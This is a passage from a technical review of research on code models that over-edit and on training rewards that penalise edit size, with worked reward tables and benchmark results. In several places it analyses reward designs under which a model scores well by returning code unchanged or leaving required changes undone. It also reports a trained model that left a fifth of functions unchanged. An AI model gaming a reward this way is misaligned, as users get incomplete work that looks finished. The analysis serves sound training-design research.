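The prompt and the editing method may also matter. Zhu and colleagues asked each model to "fix and complete" a function and return it as a block of code. The word "complete" may lead models to add code, and a model that has to write out the whole function can easily rewrite it along the way. The agents in Copilot CLI mostly used tools that replace chosen passages of a file and leave the rest unchanged. Neither study tested whether these differences matter. No model appears in both main comparisons, so differences between the models could also account for part of the gap.

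Given the repository results, a penalty on total patch size would fall mostly on tests and documentation. It would have to exclude those, or the model might learn to stop writing tests. Even a penalty on code alone would have less excess to remove than the single-function results suggest.

### Editing another model's code

Developers often use several models on the same project, so a model frequently edits code that another wrote. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether this leads to larger edits. They took functions from open-source projects written in Rust and had five models write their own versions. They kept the versions that passed the tests and didn't closely resemble the original. Each model then made the same requested change to every version, including its own.

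For each task, the researchers scaled edit sizes so that the smallest of the five edits scored 0 and the largest scored 1. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.24 on its own code and 0.38 on code by Olmo3 7B, the largest gap in the study. The four open-weight models made smaller edits to their own code in 14 of 16 comparisons, and 7 of those differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not show this pattern.

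In one case, Olmo3 7B made the requested change to a function by Qwen3.5 and also renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td`. A preference for its own style could reasonably explain edits like this. But the models successfully wrote different sets of functions, with 549 usable tasks based on Qwen3.5's code and only 68 based on Olmo3 7B's. Some of the difference may therefore come from the tasks.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* also suggests that code style has a modest effect on over-editing. When the researchers had a model rewrite the correct programs before planting bugs in them, average precision rose from 73% to about 76%. If models do edit unfamiliar code more heavily, tests on code they wrote themselves will underestimate how much they over-edit in a shared project.

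### Requests that never end

Unlike fixing a bug, tidying up code has no natural end. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when little is left to improve. They used 50 short Java programs that were already clean and 10 larger pieces of highly graded student coursework. A simulated user asked the agent to refactor the code (improve its structure without changing what it does) and repeated the request for ten turns, never saying what to change or why.

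The five models edited the code in 2,546 of 3,000 turns, and none reliably stopped editing. On the short programs, GPT-5.4 made edits in every turn, and its changes over the ten turns totalled 31 times the original code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the least code before its first turn without an edit, but that was still about eight times the original.

Claude Opus 4.8 stopped editing the short programs soonest, after about three turns on average, but it resumed when the requests continued. Its further changes totalled 6.7 times the size of the original code, more than any other model made after stopping. On the coursework, it edited the code in 72% of the turns in which it appeared to say that no change was needed. The researchers detected those statements by matching phrases, so some may have referred to only part of the code.

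Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn. Complexity and the number of common design flaws fell sharply and then levelled off, while the connections between parts of the code kept increasing. The models also removed code they had added in earlier turns. GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 such classes, methods or similar elements per short program.

This is different from over-editing a bug fix, because the user asked for every round of changes. Jiang and colleagues describe their simulated user as deliberately demanding, and few real users would repeat a vague request ten times. The repetition could also reasonably be interpreted as a sign that the user wasn't satisfied. Even so, the study shows that these models rarely do nothing, which was the baseline for earlier impact penalties. An edit penalty would make doing nothing more likely, but it would apply equally to the first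 turn, when the changes did improve the code.

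## Building an edit penalty into the training reward

A designer who wants a model to make smaller edits can add a term for edit size to the reward for passing tests. But the smallest edit is no edit, so the model could score well without fixing anything. The designs below differ mainly in how they prevent this.

### Rewarding a model for doing nothing

The simplest reward adds a score for correctness to a score for similarity:

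reward = 0.5 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × similarity to the original

Here similarity is 1 minus the normalised token distance. In the exam-score function, where `>` should be `>=`, the bug shows only when a score equals the cutoff, so the unrepaired function might pass four tests out of five. Three possible answers would then earn:

| Answer | Tests passed | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
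| Unchanged function | 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 |
| One-token fix | 1 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Ten-line rewrite | 1 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The one-token fix earns the highest reward, but a model that hasn't found it gets a much higher reward for returning the function unchanged than for repairing it with a rewrite. If a GRPO group contains only unchanged functions and correct rewrites, training makes the model more likely to return the function unchanged. Similarly, a robot stands idle when λ is too high.

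Giving credit only when every test passes reduces the problem but does not remove it. Under this rule, the unchanged function earns 0.5, a correct rewrite still earns 0.61, and a failed rewrite earns 0.11. If a model can repair the function only by rewriting it, it therefore gets a higher expected reward from rewriting the function than from leaving it unchanged only when more than 77% of its rewrites pass.

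A reward with partial credit can work if the task is easy enough. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *AiXapply*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to merge a snippet of new code into an existing file without changing anything else. Their reward was

max(0, 1 − 0.25 × wrong lines inside the target region − 0.35 × changed lines outside it)

The reward penalises changes outside the region, called side effects, more heavily than errors inside it. If the snippet changes one line, a model that returns the file unchanged scores 0.75, while one that makes the change correctly but also alters one unrelated line scores 0.65. The trained model still produced the correct file 93.8% of the time, probably because the snippet already specified what to write. A version trained only to imitate correct answers did about as well, at 94.4%.

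Rewards that don't measure distance from the original program avoid the problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a model on code repair with a reward for similarity to a human developer's patch. A model that changes nothing produces an empty patch, which has nothing in common with the developer's. But two good patches can look quite different, and the reward tended to be unreliable when the textual similarity was below 0.5. A similarity score from another language model, meant to reflect the patches' meaning, remained useful at low values.

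*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses a "do no harm" reward based on the program's behaviour. A repair earns 1 if it fixes a known failing test and breaks none of the tests that passed before. Otherwise it earns 0, so leaving the program unchanged earns nothing. Checking for newly broken tests is closer to the original idea of a side effect than any measure of edit size. But a one-token fix and a ten-line rewrite both earn 1 if they meet the condition, so the reward doesn't train a model to prefer the smaller edit.

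### Subtracting the excess from the reward

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,141 programs, each with between one and ten planted bugs. For each program, the model produced 16 repairs, which they scored as follows:

passing repair: reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance

failing repair: reward = −0.2

An unchanged program fails its tests and earns −0.2, while the minimal fix earns 0.1. But a correct repair with an excess of 0.3 earns 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, the same as a failure, and one with a larger excess earns less than a failure.

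Their version of GRPO computes the advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward. In a small group with a mean of −0.18, this gives:

| Repair | Excess | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token fix | 0 | 0.10 | +0.28 |
| Correct repair with a few extra tokens | 0.10 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| Unchanged function | – | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Ten-line rewrite | 0.72 | −0.62 | −0.44 |

Training on this group would discourage the correct rewrite far more strongly than the unchanged function.

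How much this matters depends on how the model edits before training. The untrained Qwen3-4B's correct repairs had an average excess of 0.089 on programs with one bug, so a typical one would receive a reward of about 0.01, well above the reward for a failure. GPT-5.5's correct repairs had an average excess of 0.299. They would receive −0.199 on average, almost exactly the same as failures, so training might teach the model very little about correctness. A designer using the formula on such a model would need to lower either the score for failure or the coefficient on the excess.

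The training worked well for Qwen3-4B. In a version of the experiment with exactly one bug per program, the average excess fell to 0.024, while Pass@1 went from 74.5% to 75.3%. In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the reward. They tested each version on 400 programs with kinds of bug that the training hadn't included:

| Reward | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
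|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit size (full reward) | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the full reward cut the excess by almost three quarters, and the model repaired 19 more of the 400 programs. Adding cognitive complexity to the reward backfired, since that model's repairs added more complexity than any other's. Zhu and colleagues think the measure is too coarse for such small bugs. Most good repairs add no complexity, so the measure can't distinguish between them.

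A reward for edit size alone did nearly as well as the full reward, which is surprising because the edit-size reward appears to have the same flaw as the plain sum. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result largely to their dataset. They inserted every bug themselves, so the correct answer is always very close to the program the model receives, and a model that learns to make tiny edits while trying to fix a bug will often fix it.

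This doesn't explain why the model kept trying to fix the code. An unchanged program is even closer to the original than the minimal fix, though only slightly (by 0.06 for the exam-score function). One possible reason is that the prompt asks for a fix, so the model rarely returns the program unchanged, and GRPO can only reinforce answers the model produces. An edit-only reward would be much riskier on real bugs, where a correct fix may need many lines.

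Learning to make smaller edits doesn't seem to require much change to the model. Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, whose size depends on a number called the rank. At rank 1 the excess was still 0.166, but at rank 64 it was 0.051, about the same as with full training, and Pass@1 was 79.7%. They conclude that minimal editing is largely a preference and not a new coding skill. Training also steadily reduced the excess in larger Qwen3 models, up to 14 billion parameters, without lowering Pass@1.

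The search for the best settings was not thorough because of the compute it required. It is therefore unclear whether 0.3, the excess at which a correct repair scores the same as a failure, is a good choice even for these models.

### Penalising edits only when most attempts succeed

*QiMeng-PRepair* describes a reward, used in a method called EA-GRPO, under which a correct repair always earns more than a wrong one:

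wrong repair: reward = 0

correct repair: reward = 1 − β × σ(*z*) if the penalty is on, and 1 if it is off

The penalty is on only when the share of correct repairs in the group reaches a threshold α. To find *z*, the method takes the repair's line-level edit cost, subtracts the mean cost of the group's correct repairs and divides by their standard deviation. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then turns *z* into a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.05, correct repairs earn:

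| Edit cost | σ(*z*) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the mean | 0.27 | 0.987 |
| At the mean | 0.50 | 0.975 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 0.73 | 0.963 |

Even a very large correct edit receives a reward of at least 0.95. The calculation also doesn't require a known minimal fix, because it compares the repairs only with the buggy program and with each other. If fixing a bug requires twenty lines, all the correct repairs will be long, and the method penalises only those that are long compared with the rest.

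The threshold, α, is there so that the model learns to repair programs before it learns to repair them without unnecessary edits. In the main Python experiment, α was 0.8 and the model produced eight repairs for each program, so the penalty applied only if at least seven were correct.

### When the penalty strength cancels out

A coefficient of 0.05 looks small, but EA-GRPO keeps the usual GRPO advantage, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every repair in a group is correct, then

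reward of repair *i* − mean reward = −β × (σ(*zᵢ*) − mean of σ(*z*))

standard deviation of the rewards = β × standard deviation of σ(*z*)

Dividing one by the other cancels β, so in such a group a coefficient of 0.05 has exactly the same effect as one of 0.25.

β matters again as soon as one repair fails. Suppose a model produces eight repairs of the exam-score function, some of them the one-token fix and the others the ten-line rewrite:

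| Group | β | Advantage of the fix | Advantage of the rewrite | Advantage of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fixes, 4 rewrites | 0.05 | +1.00 | −1.00 | – |
| 4 fixes, 4 rewrites | 0.25 | +1.00 | −1.00 | – |
| 4 fixes, 3 rewrites, 1 failure | 0.05 | +0.41 | +0.34 | −2.64 |
| 4 fixes, 3 rewrites, 1 failure | 0.25 | +0.54 | +0.15 | −2.60 |

When all eight repairs are correct, training strongly discourages the rewrites. When one repair fails, training encourages the rewrites almost as much as the fixes, because the reward gap between correct and incorrect repairs accounts for most of the standard deviation. Most of the pressure towards small edits must therefore come from programs that the model already repairs every time. The threshold is partly redundant, because normalisation already weakens the penalty in groups with failures.

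### Results of the gated penalty

To make training data, the researchers asked each model to put bugs into correct programs. They sampled 32 buggy versions of each program and kept the four that differed most from one another, which gave about 10,000 buggy programs in Python and 11,000 in Verilog. They then trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models with EA-GRPO and compared them with the models they had trained on the same data for correctness alone.

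| Model and language | Pass@1, correctness only | Pass@1, with penalty | fix₁@1, correctness only | fix₁@1, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, Python | 80.5% | 79.1% | 34.3% | 68.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, Python | 89.8% | 91.2% | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, Verilog | 47.9% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 37.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, Verilog | 68.4% | 68.7% | 8.5% | 68.1% |

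The penalty roughly doubled the smaller model's share of answers that were both correct and minimal. It raised the larger model's share eightfold on Verilog, where 99% of the correct repairs were no larger than the known fix, compared with 12% without the penalty. Pass@1 rose in three of the four cases and fell slightly in the other.

The penalty looks worse for the small model in Python if a user can sample several answers. Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten answers is correct, was 86.5% before training, 88.4% after training for correctness and 81.1% after training with the penalty. That last figure is barely higher than the 79.1% for a single answer, so the model was evidently giving much the same answer each time. It now failed consistently on some programs that it used to repair occasionally. For the larger model in Python, pass@10 was 93.2%, close to the 93.8% before training,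 and on Verilog both models scored at least as high as before training.

The researchers also varied α and β for the larger model in Python:

| α | β | Pass@1 | fix₁@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (penalty always on) | 0.05 | 90.7% | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.1% | 80.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.8% | 77.9% |
| Penalty never on | – | 89.8% | 47.4% |

Removing the threshold lowered Pass@1 by less than half a percentage point. According to *QiMeng-PRepair*, setting α too low can make the model neglect correctness, but there is little sign of this at β = 0.05. The worst result came from a run with both a lower threshold and a larger β, so it doesn't show which change was responsible.

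Raising β to 0.25 lowered Pass@1 by 2.4 percentage points and didn't make the repairs more minimal. This is odd, because with α = 0.8 and eight repairs per group, β can only matter in groups with exactly one failure. The drop in Pass@1 is about four of the 164 test programs, so some of it may be chance variation between training runs. According to the paper, the best settings vary with the difficulty of the dataset.

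Smaller edits also made the models faster with speculative decoding. The version used here copies runs of tokens from the user's program as guesses, and the model checks several guesses at once, which is quicker than generating the tokens one by one. More guesses are right when the model changes less of the program. On Verilog, training with the penalty raised the speed from 24.3 to 28.2 tokens per second, while training for correctness alone lowered it to 15.9.

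### Multiplying edit size by test results

Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B, which had made the largest edits in their comparison of five models. They multiplied a score for similarity by a score for execution:

reward = similarity score × execution score

similarity score = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_model / D_developer)

execution score = 0.2 × builds + 0.4 × old tests passed + 0.4 × new tests passed

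D is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). D_developer, the size of the developer's own edit, is an estimate of how much change the task needs. "Old tests" are those the function passed before the edit, and "new tests" are those it failed. A perfect edit of the same size as the developer's earns 1/1.33 = 0.75.

A product seems to rule out any reward for doing nothing, because a score of zero on one side makes the whole reward zero. But an unchanged function doesn't score zero for execution. If it builds and still passes its old tests, it gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The formula would give these rewards for the exam-score function, where the known fix adds one character on one line:

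| Answer | Similarity score | Execution score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged function | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| One-token fix | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ten-line rewrite | below 0.01 | 1 | below 0.01 |

For larger tasks, a fully correct edit whose D is more than about twice the developer's earns less than an unchanged function that builds. Because D multiplies characters by lines, an edit reaches that point when it is only about 40% larger than the developer's in both.

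The unchanged function often doesn't build, because the rest of the project already uses the new version. Even so, the trained model returned the function unchanged in 20% of its answers. Zhong and colleagues consider this reasonable when a model can't complete a request. For many users, an unchanged function may be better than a broken one, provided the model's output makes clear that it hasn't made the change.

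They trained the model on 355 tasks, all with code written by Qwen3.5, and tested it on code by five models. The next table gives edit sizes on the same 0-to-1 scale as their comparison of models, now among seven editors.

| Code written by | Edit size before | Edit size after | All tests passed before | All tests passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 16.9% | 19.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | 0.22 | 16.2% | 18.4% |
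| Olmo3 7B | 0.47 | 0.21 | 24.1% | 20.3% |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.51 | 0.24 | 20.0% | 25.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 12.4% | 20.9% |

After training, edit sizes fell by more than half, and the success rate rose on code written by every model except Olmo3 7B itself. That exception comes from only 79 tasks, of which the model solved 19 before training and 16 after. Among the tasks where the trained model edited the function, it passed a larger share of the tests than the original model on code written by all five models, so the improvement elsewhere doesn't come from leaving functions unchanged.

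However, much of the reduction in edit size comes from unsuccessful edits. On the tasks that both versions solved, the average number of characters changed fell by 20% on Qwen3.5's code and by 33% on GPT-OSS's, but rose by 2% on Olmo3.1's. The benefit for these edits, which a user would be most likely to keep, is considerably smaller than in the main comparison.

The penalty also discouraged some changes that the task required. In one task, the model had to replace the type `LexError` with `Reject` throughout a function. The original model made the replacement, but the trained model kept the old type and made an unrelated change instead. Zhong and colleagues found that this happened especially often when the model had to update a name throughout the code, which changes many lines for what looks like a minor purpose.

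### Preserving the meaning of an argument

Prose can't be run against tests, so a designer needs another way to judge both the result and the edit. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) trains a model to make online arguments more appropriate, for example by removing insults or clarifying confused reasoning. The model suggests separate edits, and the writer can accept or reject each one.

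Their reward doesn't measure the size of an edit. It applies three checks to each one:

- the edited sentence must stay close in meaning to the original sentence
- the edit must not make the sentence less fluent
- its pattern of kept, deleted, added and replaced words must resemble the patterns in human revisions

The thresholds for meaning and pattern come from a large collection of human edits to Wikipedia, scientific papers and news. An edit that passes all three checks counts as human-like. The reward is then

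*w* × appropriateness of the edited argument + (1 − *w*) × share of edits that are human-like

where a classifier scores appropriateness from 0 to 1 after only the human-like edits have been applied. If there are none, the first term is zero.

Suppose *w* is 0.5 and the model suggests four edits, of which three pass. If these bring the argument's appropriateness to 0.6, the reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68. A single edit that replaces the whole argument with a polite but different one fails the check on meaning and earns nothing. A trivial edit, such as adding a comma, could pass every check and earn 0.55 even if the argument's appropriateness stayed at 0.1. This is a milder form of the reward for doing nothing, but training didn't lead the model to exploit it. The number of human-like edits in the 225 test arguments rose from 960 to 1,221 after training.

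| Llama-3.1-8B | Arguments made appropriate | Human-like edits | Arguments made appropriate by human-like edits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 54.3% | 29.8% |
| Trained for appropriateness only | 89.8% | 31.6% | 32.4% |
| Trained with the full reward | 42.2% | 66.9% | 36.4% |

The three checks reduced success far more here than the edit penalties did in code repair. The model trained for appropriateness alone succeeded more than twice as often, mostly through edits that failed at least one check. This gap is partly inherent in the task, because correcting a very inappropriate argument may require changing what it says. But if a writer accepts only human-like edits, the full reward gives the best result.

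Without the fluency check, the share of human-like edits fell from 66.9% to 33.3%. Without the check on edit patterns, the share rose to 70.9%, although the model made fewer human-like edits in total. Most of the fall in success came from combining the checks on meaning and fluency. The model made 77.3% of the arguments appropriate with the check on meaning alone, but only 43.1% with both.

Ziegenbein and colleagues also fed the edited arguments back into the model, for eleven rounds in all. The share of appropriate arguments rose by 24 percentage points, but similarity to the original fell from 0.74 to about 0.50. Each round starts from the previous round's text, so earlier changes count as part of the original, much as they do with a stepwise baseline. Small edits that each preserve the meaning of a sentence can therefore add up to a different argument.

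Three human judges nevertheless preferred the version after eleven rounds. When they compared four revisions of each of 100 arguments, it came first 82% of the time, compared with 9% for the version after one round. But the judges were rating overall quality and hadn't written the arguments themselves, and a writer might care more about the lost meaning.

### When smaller edits cost correctness

For the exam-score function, the four rewards in the next table all give the most to the one-token fix. They differ in how they rank a correct but bloated repair against no repair at all:

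| Reward | Unchanged function | One-token fix | Ten-line rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Zhu and colleagues | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.62 |
| *QiMeng-PRepair*, β = 0.05 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.75 | below 0.01 |

Of the four rewards, only EA-GRPO ranks the rewrite above the unchanged function. This makes it the safest choice for a model that can't yet find small fixes, since the model never gets a higher reward for leaving the function unchanged. The other rewards seem to need a model that is already fairly good at the task. Qwen3-4B repaired about three quarters of its programs before training, and its success rate held up. Olmo3 7B solved fewer than a fifth of its tasks, and after training it left a fifth of the functions unchanged. Similarly, the household robot that had the penalty from the start of training ended its episodes early.

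Where the penalty raised correctness, it probably did so because rewriting code creates new mistakes. *QiMeng-PRepair* gives the example of a function that should round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15, but rounds them the wrong way. The model trained only for correctness replaced the whole function, and its new version turns −14.5 into −14. The model trained with the penalty kept the existing logic and corrected two lines. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that needed one new case in a list. The original Olmo3 7B also invented a type definition with invalid syntax, which stopped the program from building, while the trained model added only the case.

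On Verilog, the penalty reduced unnecessary changes in the larger Qwen model's edits, but the model passed the tests about as often as it did without the penalty. Its pass rate didn't improve because its bloated rewrites had been no less reliable than small fixes.

The clearest losses came from penalties that were too strong and from tasks that needed large changes. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, Pass@1 was almost 5 percentage points lower than with no penalty. In the argument experiment, the three checks together more than halved the success rate. A planted bug always has a correct fix very close to the original program, so a model that stays close to the original is also more likely to be right. But when a developer wants a type renamed throughout a function, or a writer wants an abusive argument made civil, every good answer differs substantially from the original. Unless the penalty is designed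 to allow for this, it will favour incomplete edits.

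## Edit penalties compared with simpler methods, and tested on new tasks

A penalty in the training reward is one of several ways to get smaller edits. A user can ask for them, a developer can fine-tune a model on examples of small repairs, and a program can remove needless code from a finished patch. Asking takes almost no effort and usually helps, so it makes sense to try it first. For someone who can train the model, a penalty usually shrinks edits more, and models trained with one have also made smaller edits on new kinds of bug and in other programming languages. But nearly all of that evidence comes from small models repairing single functions.

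### Asking for a smaller edit

Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of a prompt in 50 settings, each a frontier model with or without extended reasoning. The standard version ended "Fix and complete my function." The second added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" and was otherwise identical. Adding the clause reduced the average excess edit distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and reduced added cognitive complexity by 27%. Average Pass@1 rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. Excess edit distance fell in all 50 settings, and Pass@1 rose in 40.

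| Model | Excess without clause | Excess with clause | Pass@1 without | Pass@1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 0.395 | 0.226 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.232 | 0.171 | 82.0% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 0.070 | 0.056 | 91.8% | 93.2% |

The clause helped most with models that had been rewriting heavily, but differences between models remained. Even with the clause, GPT-5.5 had more than twice the excess of Opus 4.7 without it.

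Stricter wording reduced the excess further. On Qwen3-14B, the clause lowered it from 0.123 to 0.074, a request for the smallest possible patch lowered it to 0.035, and a budget of three lines lowered it to 0.024. Pass@1 stayed between 79% and 81%. A three-line budget suits this benchmark because none of its known fixes changes more than two lines, but it would rule out a correct fix for a bug that needs ten.

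*QiMeng-PRepair* reports less consistent effects from a similar instruction, "Please make sure to make minimal changes to the buggy code." The last column of the next table shows results for training with the paper's edit penalty instead. As before, fix₁@1 is the share of answers that are correct and no larger than the known fix.

| Model and language | Pass@1 without → with instruction | fix₁@1 without → with instruction | fix₁@1 after training with penalty |
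|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Python | 84.5% → 86.9% | 52.2% → 62.6% | – |
| GPT-4, Verilog | 69.5% → 56.0% | 2.3% → 22.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Python | 90.7% → 92.2% | 44.9% → 63.8% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Verilog | 56.7% → 68.0% | 19.1% → 42.3% | – |
| Qwen 3B, Python | 53.8% → 50.9% | 33.7% → 32.1% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3B, Verilog | 45.9% → 44.5% | 34.1% → 34.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 86.3% → 87.2% | 60.7% → 66.5% | 81.6% |
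| Qwen 7B, Verilog | 57.4% → 57.1% | 36.7% → 38.0% | 68.1% |

GPT-4 did 13.5 percentage points worse on Verilog with the instruction, and *QiMeng-PRepair* cites this drop as a reason to train models instead of prompting them. But the other three losses in the paper were all under 3 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 11 points on the same Verilog programs with the same instruction. So neither Verilog nor the instruction's wording can fully explain GPT-4's loss.

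A likelier explanation is that GPT-4 had been passing the Verilog tests by rewriting the program from scratch. Without the instruction, only about 3% of its correct Verilog repairs were as small as the known fix. The instruction discouraged rewriting, and GPT-4, an old model, may not have been good enough at finding Verilog bugs to fix them in place. Its chance of success in ten attempts fell much less, from 89.5% to 84.4%, so it could still repair most of the programs given enough tries. Most of the newer models that Zhu and colleagues tested could probably find a small bug in a short Python function, and for them rewriting mainly added opportunities for mistakes. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. An average over 50 settings also hides individual losses, such as the 3.8 points that DeepSeek R1 lost.

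*Precise Debugging Benchmark* describes the reverse experiment, which removed the request for minimal edits from its standard prompt. Precision, roughly the share of edited lines that were needed, fell for every model tested. It fell by 40 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1-Codex ended below 20%. The paper calls such prompts "necessary but insufficient", since GPT-5.1-Codex had reached only about 40% even with the request. Letting models revise their answers, with or without test results and error messages, raised the pass rate, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell.

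The evidence from whole repositories is weaker. Luo and colleagues sorted 28 repair systems by whether their prompts explicitly asked for minimal changes. Systems with the request produced patches with 209% more changed lines than the developers' patches, compared with 191% for systems without it. The request could still help, because the systems differed in many other ways, and builders may be most likely to add it when their system writes long patches. Goel and colleagues planned a controlled test of preservation prompts on repository agents but didn't run it.

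For the Qwen models, training with a penalty did far more than the instruction in three of the four cases. *QiMeng-PRepair* gives no results for the two combined. Training at this scale also doesn't take much compute. Zhu and colleagues' runs on a 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours per 100 training steps on eight A100 GPUs. But people who use a closed model through its provider usually can't train it this way, so for them the instruction is the practical option.

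### Four ways to train the same model

A developer who does train a model could use a simpler method than reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues compared four methods on Qwen3-4B:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the known minimal fix.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning has the model write eight repairs of each program and trains it to reproduce the three smallest that pass the tests.
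- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also starts from eight repairs, and trains the model to favour the smallest passing one over the largest.
- Penalised reinforcement learning is the method from the previous section, which reinforces the better-scoring of 16 repairs.

They tested each trained model on the bug types used in its training and on 20 new types, such as `min` in place of `max`, or `break` in place of `continue`. They also ran LiveCodeBench, a general set of programming problems on which the untrained model scored 32.6%. Each bug entry in the next table lists Pass@1, excess edit distance and added cognitive complexity, in that order.

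| Method | Familiar bug types | New bug types | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.2% / 0.002 / 0.000 | 45.8% / −0.008 / 0.006 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% / 0.100 / 0.435 | 78.0% / 0.107 / 0.501 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% / 0.021 / 0.113 | 78.7% / 0.092 / 0.348 | 28.0% |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 80.2% / 0.046 / 0.112 | 78.2% / 0.050 / 0.185 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning was almost perfect on familiar bugs, but its success rate halved on new ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Every correct answer in the training data reverses one or more alterations from a fixed list, such as `<` changed to `<=`. A model can do well by learning to reverse those alterations, without working out what the program is supposed to do. That doesn't help with a bug that isn't on the list, such as a `min` that should be a `max`. The tiny excess on new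 bugs is misleading, because it is measured only on repairs that pass, and more than half of the repairs failed.

Rejection-sampled fine-tuning also trains the model to reproduce given answers, but the model wrote those answers itself, and its success rate was the same on familiar and new bugs. Imitation therefore isn't the whole problem. The difference is probably that the model's own repairs reflect its usual way of solving problems, while the programmatic fixes reflect how the researchers made the bugs. However, the model can copy only repairs it already produces, and many of these were larger than necessary.

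DPO was as successful as reinforcement learning on new bugs, but its excess was almost twice as large. The order changed somewhat when Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with exactly one bug in every program:

| Method | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| SFT | 39.0% | −0.001 |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 75.8% | 0.061 |
| DPO | 64.0% | 0.013 |
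| Penalised reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 0.024 |

Here DPO made smaller edits than reinforcement learning but lost more than 10 percentage points of Pass@1. Penalised reinforcement learning wasn't the best on every measure in either comparison, but it was the only method that kept its edits small without a serious loss elsewhere. It was also the only one that didn't lower the LiveCodeBench score. Its advantage doesn't seem to come from the larger number of samples, since with 8 repairs per program instead of 16, it reached a Pass@1 of 76.3% and an excess of 0.030 on the new bug types.

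### A preference or a skill?

Zhu and colleagues' full LoRA results fit their view that minimal editing is mostly a preference. In LoRA, a higher rank means more trainable weights.

| Rank | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Change on LiveCodeBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 0.166 | −2.2 |
| 8 | 77.5% | 0.112 | −2.2 |
| 16 | 80.5% | 0.087 | −0.5 |
| 32 | 79.5% | 0.065 | −1.1 |
| 64 | 79.7% | 0.051 | +0.1 |

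Pass@1 stopped rising at rank 16, while the edits kept shrinking up to rank 64. The smaller edits probably didn't come from better debugging, or Pass@1 would have kept rising too. The effect of the preservation clause supports this, because a model that makes smaller edits as soon as it is asked to must already be able to make them.

This probably holds only for models that can find the bug. When asked to make smaller edits to Verilog code, GPT-4 did so, but many more of its repairs failed. To make precise repairs, a model that can't find the bug seems to need that skill as well as a preference for small edits, and a penalty alone might teach it to make small edits in the wrong place.

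### Giving more weight to the code that should stay

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, propose a form of supervised training that doesn't treat every part of the answer alike. They line up the buggy program with its fixed version and mark the tokens that the two have in common. The training loss is then

loss = Σ wₜ × ℓₜ ÷ Σ wₜ

where ℓₜ measures how unlikely the model considered the correct token at position *t*. The weight wₜ is above 1 for a token that the fix shares with the buggy program, and 1 for any other. In the exam-score function, every token of the fix except the corrected `>=` would receive the extra weight, so the model is under more pressure to copy the function accurately than to change it. The method also presents small repairs before large ones and trains on the prompt as well as the answer.

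They trained three models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,535 repairs and tested them on two sets of Java bugs. In the best cases, Pass@1 was 66% higher in relative terms than with standard supervised fine-tuning, and the average edit distance was 33% lower. These gains come from the whole method, not the weights alone.

In one test, Yang and colleagues compared their method with AdaPatcher (Dai and colleagues, 2025) on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. AdaPatcher first locates the bug and then learns from preferences between smaller and larger repairs. With the same underlying model, Yang and colleagues' method raised Pass@1 from 5.9% to 10.1% and lowered the median edit distance from 61 to 42.

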